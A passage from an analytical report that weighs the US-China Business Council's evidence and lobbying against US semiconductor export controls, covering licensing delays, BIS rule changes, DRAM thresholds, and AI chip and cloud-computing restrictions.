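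The council came closer to measuring losses in July 2026, when it surveyed 31 respondents about export licences. Zheng reports that 36 percent had lost at least tens of millions of dollars because of delayed licences, and that some had lost hundreds of millions or billions. This result probably comes from very few companies. Perhaps only 11 or 22 answered, as with the survey's question about non-American alternatives, which would mean that four or eight reported losses this large. The council does not explain how companies calculated their losses, or whether they expected to recover some of the sales once they received a licence.

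More companies answered the general question about licensing problems. Ninety-five percent named long review times, which matches 20 of the 21 respondents shown on the chart. Seventy-one percent had delays getting a licence for China specifically. Two thirds had waited at least three months on a pending application, and 31 percent had waited between one and two years. Companies with stuck applications were probably the most eager to take part.

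BIS's annual reports to Congress, which Zheng cites, show that the average processing time for export licences rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025, while the number of applications processed fell by nearly 20 percent. These figures are not specific to chips or China, and an average for completed applications would leave out those still waiting.

The evidence on licensing delays is some of the council's best, because it does not depend on whether the controls are too strict. If BIS takes a year to approve a harmless sale, the American company may lose the customer and the United States gains no security. BIS might sometimes be delaying sales that it would otherwise refuse, and this argument does not apply to those. Sullivan attributes the stalled reviews to administrative delays, a lack of capacity and disagreement inside BIS about which policy to follow.

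### From Chinese revenue to American research and jobs

The council's claim that Chinese revenue supports American research has some economic logic. Designing a new chip or chipmaking machine costs about the same whether a company sells ten or a thousand, so a large market makes the cost easier to recover. Sullivan's 2025 report describes China as the world's largest source of demand for semiconductors.

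How much research a company loses depends on what it would have done with the profits. In 2026 the council asked how operations in China had benefited those in the United States, and 127 people answered:

| Benefit | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Funded global expansion | 53% |
| Provided dividends to shareholders | 45% |
| Added to US employment | 33% |
| Funded US research and development | 32% |
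| Expanded US manufacturing | 24% |

A third of respondents did report a link between profits and research, but more said that the profits went to shareholders. The respondents come from all industries, and chip companies may well spend a larger share of their profits on research than the average respondent. To show that the controls reduce American research, the council would need evidence that the affected companies cut their research budgets.

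In March 2025 the US-China Business Council told BIS that the controls had led members to cut back research and lay off workers in the United States. The filing does not name any of these companies or give the number of layoffs. The closest survey result it cites is that 19 percent of affected respondents had experienced delays to product planning and development. Such delays are costly, but a missing part or a slow licence could cause them without any cut in the research budget.

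The filing also says that 91 percent of members consider China important for their global competitiveness, including the 18 percent who chose "somewhat important" in the 2024 survey. In 2026, 92 percent of respondents said their operations in China had made a profit the year before, up from 82 percent in the previous survey. That figure does not show how large the profits were, and companies badly hurt by controls could be among the other 8 percent, but it does not suggest that controls have caused a general collapse in the income members say they need.

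The council's strongest outside evidence is an April 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The filing says that controls on semiconductors reduced the market value of affected American suppliers by $130 billion and did not lead to new supply chain partnerships. The researchers compared how suppliers' share prices moved after the US government restricted their Chinese customers with the movement they would have expected from the wider market. This method has an advantage over the council's surveys because it relies on trades by investors with their own money at stake, rather than companies' answers to a lobby group.

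The $130 billion is a fall in market value, not lost sales. A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and it reflects what investors expect the company to earn over many years. A fall after new controls can partly reflect fear of further controls or Chinese retaliation, and investors may turn out to be wrong. The figure also covers only the affected suppliers, so it leaves out any American company that gained. It is good evidence that investors expected controls to be costly, but it does not show how much research or how many jobs the country lost.

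A company's revenue after an export control depends on whether it can find other buyers. CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, which draws on the New York Fed study, concludes that the affected companies were generally not finding them. Nvidia, which the 2022 rule shut out of the high-end Chinese market, has found many other buyers. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) that the company's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Nvidia might have earned even more with free access to China, but while demand for AI chips is this strong, it can sell many of the chips elsewhere. A company that makes parts for chipmaking machines has far fewer potential customers, so a lost Chinese order would be much harder to replace.

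## Changes the council asked for and what the government did

The council's first set of requests has the clearest outcome, because BIS answered public comments topic by topic when it revised the chip rules in October 2023. BIS explained most of the terms that had confused exporters and dropped some restrictions. The council later went further, asking for controls to loosen as technology advances and foreign substitutes appear. BIS has moved in that direction on AI chips, but the main controls on chipmaking equipment were still in place as of June 2026.

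### Terms in the first rule

In January 2023 the US-China Business Council asked whether a restricted "facility" included offices where engineers only design chips and sites that only test them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2023 rule on equipment, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, the controls do not cover buildings where companies only develop chips, or assembly, testing and packaging that do not change a chip's level of technology.

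The council had less success with factories that make both older and advanced chips. It wanted older production to continue in a building that also has an advanced line. BIS kept applying the control to the whole building, so a supplier needs a licence even for equipment meant for the older line. American companies probably lose some harmless sales as a result, but BIS would struggle to check which line a Chinese factory used a machine on.

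BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule and did not name the commenters in its replies, so most of the changes cannot be attributed to the council alone. The council's letter is most recognisable in the reply about freight companies, where BIS repeated one of its sentences almost word for word. The council pointed out that these companies often lack the technical details to tell whether a shipment is restricted. BIS replied that the restriction on "support" covers a logistics company only when it delivers a restricted item or authorises the delivery. It also confirmed that Americans need a licence only if they know they are doing something the rule restricts. That reduced the legal risk but gave carriers no more information about their cargo.

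The council suggested limiting "facilitation" to authorising, servicing or supporting advanced chip production. BIS defined it more broadly as making a shipment easier by helping to bring it about, but exempted clerical, administrative and legal work. This answered the council's question about Americans who process payments. Clerical staff can send invoices and collect money if they only carry out someone else's decision, but an American manager who takes part in a decision to ship restricted goods needs a licence.

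Like the council, several commenters wanted a list of the factories that make advanced chips. They complained that two exporters could investigate the same factory and reach different conclusions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it generally shared their preference for a list, but warned that no such list would be complete. On the same day it added 13 organisations to the Entity List, but these developed AI models and chips and were not factories. An exporter that cannot find out whether a Chinese factory makes advanced chips still needs a licence to send it chipmaking equipment, materials or software. BIS argued that Chinese companies could reduce the disruption by being open about what they make. A complete list would have been easier for exporters, but a chipmaker could have evaded it by moving advanced production to an unlisted factory.

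The biggest change was to the US-person restrictions. BIS exempted individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied and partner countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of the employer. It wanted to remove a reason for those companies to avoid hiring Americans. The exemption helped engineers more than it helped the council's members, because it covers only individuals and American companies also count as "US persons". Under the US rule, an American engineer at a Dutch toolmaker could service an advanced Chinese factory, while an American toolmaker still needed a licence. BIS did let American companies service certain restricted foreign-made machines in factories that do not make advanced chips.

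BIS also stopped requiring licences to ship the most ordinary goods, such as screws and tubing, to Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. The US-China Business Council acknowledged in January 2024 that this had partly met its concerns. The council had also asked for a study of how the controls affect American competitiveness. In reply to a similar comment, BIS said it would invite public input for its next annual report to Congress. Public input would give BIS companies' views but would not by itself measure the controls' effects.

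### Weaker chips and broken consoles

The October 2023 rules created a licence exception for certain chips just below the thresholds, but sellers had to notify BIS first and wait for an answer. The US-China Business Council objected that this was "a slimmed-down license" rather than an exception. It proposed that BIS review each product once, after which companies might only have to report their sales once a year. It also wanted companies to be allowed to report after shipping the chips.

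The council was right that the exception worked much like a licence. But advance notice allows BIS to stop a sale, while from a report after shipment it would only learn where the chips had gone. BIS had good reason to be careful with chips near the threshold, since it had just tightened the rules because of them.

The council's request about repairs was much narrower. Some videogame consoles contain chips powerful enough to fall under the controls, and the council said Chinese law requires manufacturers to provide replacement parts for up to two years after a sale. It asked for an exception for consoles sold before the new rules took effect, and suggested that customers could return the broken part for the manufacturer to destroy, so that repairs couldn't be used to export extra chips.

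This is one of the council's most reasonable requests, but the Bureau of Industry and Security had already done something similar. It had allowed an exception for replacement parts since 2022, and in October 2023 it added one for sending foreign-made items to China temporarily for inspection and repair. The council did not explain why these exceptions were not enough for consoles.

### Who counts as a Chinese customer

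Under the headquarters test, an exporter has to know where a customer's ultimate parent is based. The US-China Business Council called the test vague and said it might apply to companies with only minority Chinese ownership. It also said that private companies often do not publish their ownership, so exporters could spend a lot of money on checks and still miss the customers BIS was worried about. It asked for measurable criteria, worked examples and a regularly updated list of the companies covered.

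The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the test and used it again for chip designers in its foundry rule of January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS reported "persistent efforts to evade the controls" through intermediaries and shell companies. Such evasion is the best argument for the test, because without the test a Chinese company could order the same chips through a subsidiary in another country. Exporters still have the problem of finding out who owns the subsidiary. The foundry rule did make some checks easier by listing companies BIS trusted, including 33 chip designers and 24 packaging companies.

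In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business at least half owned by one or more of them. The US-China Business Council cited an estimate that the rule covered more than 20,000 Chinese entities. The council wanted BIS to put dangerous subsidiaries on the Entity List one by one, or at least to limit the rule to goods on the US control list. Listing each subsidiary would be clearer for exporters, but a Chinese company could probably set up new subsidiaries faster than BIS could list them.

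The council also criticised the ownership threshold. The rule covers a joint venture if two unrelated blacklisted companies each own 30 percent, even though neither controls it. It does not cover a business that a single blacklisted company runs through special voting rights while owning 49 percent. The council proposed looking at control as well as ownership.

A test based on control would fit the risk better but make compliance harder. An exporter would have to study board seats and shareholder agreements, when the council's main complaint was that companies cannot even find out who owns the shares. In its comments on the headquarters test, the council had asked for measurable criteria, and a 50 percent ownership threshold is easier to measure than control.

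The council's more practical proposal was a safe harbour that would let an exporter rely on its checks for 365 days. The exporter would need official company records, a report from an ownership-data firm and a sworn statement from the customer, and must have found nothing to contradict them. A customer could still lie, but exporters would know how much checking was enough. The council also asked for exemptions for civilian hospitals, some of which have military designations, and for a general licence covering low-risk sales until allied countries adopted similar ownership rules.

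The government suspended the Affiliates Rule before it had answered any of this. On October 30, 2025, Presidents Trump and Xi reached a trade agreement under which the US would suspend the rule and China would pause the export controls it had announced on October 9. The council's *USCBC Statement on Trump-Xi Meeting* (2025) called both decisions "especially welcome news". Since the suspension was part of a bargain with China, it does not show that BIS accepted the council's objections. The suspension was also temporary, and Sullivan wrote in June 2026 that the trade truce was due to expire that November.

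### Controls that loosen over time

The council's most ambitious proposal was a sliding scale for the catch-all controls on chipmaking equipment. In 2022, BIS set the threshold for flash memory at 128 layers. Under a sliding scale, that threshold would rise as manufacturers learned to make chips with more layers, so American companies could sell equipment for production that had become ordinary. The council argued that with fixed thresholds, American losses would keep growing even after the restricted technology was no longer advanced.

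Whether this makes sense depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to keep China a certain distance behind, the threshold can rise as the leading chips improve. But BIS also wants to deny China particular military capabilities. In October 2023 it said advanced chips could help China develop autonomous and hypersonic weapons, and that China wanted its military to be able, by 2027, to deter American intervention in a crisis over Taiwan. A chip that is good enough for an autonomous weapon will still be good enough after better chips come out.

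The Bureau of Industry and Security also declined to exempt Chinese production of equipment for older chips, because it thought home-grown tools would undermine the controls on advanced factories. On this view, China's progress in making equipment is a reason to keep the controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has nevertheless accepted rising thresholds in other cases. Under the foundry rule, one way to avoid the licence requirement is for a trusted company to verify that a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, BIS set this limit to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

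In March 2025 the US-China Business Council asked for the sliding scale together with formal assessments of foreign availability. It wanted BIS to compare American products directly with Chinese ones and relax the catch-all controls where a substitute existed. Until allies adopted the same controls, BIS would also count products from countries such as Japan, Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands.

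BIS had already partly done this in October 2023, when it said it would presume approval of a licence if a foreign product outside US control performed the same function. The council did not mention this policy in its filing or explain why it had not helped. One likely reason is that each company still has to apply and wait, which a general assessment would make unnecessary.

The council's version has two problems. A Chinese machine may do the same job as an American one but produce more defective chips, so BIS would need to compare performance as well as function. Counting allied products would also let another government weaken American controls by refusing to adopt its own. Counting those products may be realistic when the Chinese buyer can get the machine anyway, but it would give allies less reason to cooperate.

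The council also asked BIS to drop the restrictions on servicing equipment until allies adopted the same ones. Under the December 2024 rules, one American chip, or one chip made with American tools, could bring a foreign machine under US control. The council proposed that these rules apply only to machines with "more than 10 percent US-origin" chips.

The council had a fair point that a toolmaker cannot realistically trace every chip in a large machine. But it did not say whether the 10 percent referred to the number of chips, their value or their share of the whole machine's value. Chips are probably a small part of the cost of most chipmaking machines, so the last measure could exempt almost every machine. The proposal also counts only chips of US origin, so it seems to exempt machines whose chips were made in foreign factories with American tools.

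These requests do not seem to have changed the main policy. Sullivan reported in June 2026 that the Biden administration's equipment controls remained in place, and again recommended adjusting controls to reflect what foreign suppliers could offer.

### The memory-chip threshold

The council's most technical complaint was that BIS had tightened the DRAM limit while calling the change a clarification. BIS originally set the limit at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres. In December 2024 it replaced this with limits on memory cell area and on how much data a chip stores per square millimetre, and six weeks later it changed both numbers.

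| Rule | Limit on cell area | Limit on memory density | Half-pitch implied by cell area |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | None | None | 18 nm (set directly) |
| December 2024 | Less than 0.0019 square micrometres | More than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre | About 17.8 nm |
| January 2025 | Less than 0.0026 square micrometres | More than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre | About 20.8 nm |

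A memory cell's area is 8, 6 or 4 times the square of its half-pitch, depending on the design. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives an area of 0.00194 square micrometres for a half-pitch of 18 nanometres, which matches a factor of 6 (6 × 0.018² = 0.00194). With the same factor, the new limit of 0.0026 square micrometres corresponds to a half-pitch of 20.8 nanometres (√(0.0026 / 6) = 0.0208 micrometres), so the council's arithmetic is correct.

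BIS explained that the earlier figures came from an industry roadmap based on a theoretical model. The cells in memory sold as 18-nanometre are larger, so some factories that BIS had meant to cover fell outside the December definition. BIS acknowledged that the new numbers would extend the controls to DRAM factories that the December rule had not covered.

The US-China Business Council replied that all the major manufacturers had mass-produced memory at 20.8 nanometres for several years, and that the most advanced products had reached 14. It warned that the rule would raise costs for American companies that put older memory in consumer products. The fact that this memory is now ordinary is an argument for the sliding scale but does not show that BIS measured it wrongly, since 18-nanometre memory would also have become older technology if BIS had never changed the definition.

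The January rule added a third test, which covers any memory chip with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that manufacturers use to stack chips into high-bandwidth memory. The council wanted BIS to keep only this test. That would exempt consumer memory, but BIS could use the test to identify a factory only once the factory was making chips for stacking. A Chinese company could therefore equip a factory for ordinary memory and switch to stackable chips later.

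The council instead proposed a general licence for companies with good compliance records, if BIS received confirmation that they would not use the American goods to make high-bandwidth memory. This would address the risk more directly, but BIS would have to trust the confirmation or find a way to check it.

### AI chips and cloud computing

The government relaxed its policy on AI chips much more than its policy on equipment. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for low-risk sales. The Trump administration rescinded it. In 2025 the administration also blocked, then allowed, sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits.

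In January 2026 BIS went further and agreed to consider sales of the more powerful Nvidia H200, the AMD MI325X and similar chips case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) sets out what an applicant has to show:

- the sale will not reduce the global chip production capacity available to American customers;
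- the Chinese buyer has adopted export compliance procedures, including screening its own customers;
- an independent laboratory or other third party in the United States has tested the chip's performance and security.

The first condition could be hard to meet while demand for AI chips is so strong, because a factory that makes chips for China could often make chips for other customers instead. The second depends heavily on the buyer's honesty.

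Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the change by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". This resembles the council's argument for a sliding scale. But BIS applied that reasoning to AI chips, where the council has little evidence that foreign suppliers can replace American ones, and not to equipment, where its evidence is better. The decision is also hard to reconcile with BIS's warning a year earlier that advanced chips could help China build AI for autonomous weapons and weapons of mass destruction.

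In the council's June 2026 survey report, Sullivan wrote that US policy was sending "mixed signals". He contrasted the end of the AI Diffusion Rule and the looser limits on some advanced chips with the equipment controls, stalled licences and pressure from Congress for tougher measures. He concluded that companies found it no easier to operate than before. The report does not mention the H20 or H200 by name, and it contains no view on whether the government was right to allow their sale.

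The government then tightened its policy on cloud computing, which lets a Chinese company use advanced chips in another country without importing them. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, reported that the Trump administration issued rules on November 16, 2026 to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers and so limit China's ability to train its best AI models on them. Rhodium Group's estimates support this reasoning, since they show a larger US lead in computing power when Chinese companies cannot rent American chips.

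The US-China Business Council made four requests about such controls in January 2024. It wanted public comment on any proposal before it took effect, a formal study of the economic and strategic effects, coordination with allies, and rules aimed at a small, clearly defined group of risky organisations. BIS had asked in October 2023 whether controls on cloud computing were feasible, so companies could comment on the idea three years before the rule, but the council wanted comment on an actual proposal. The rule's aim of limiting China's AI training as a whole also seems broader than the targeting the council wanted.

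A study of the effects could have tested the council's warning about losing customers to foreign cloud companies. Coordination with allies may matter less for cloud services than for equipment, because foreign cloud companies that want the best AI chips also buy them from Nvidia. A control attached to the chips could cover those companies too.
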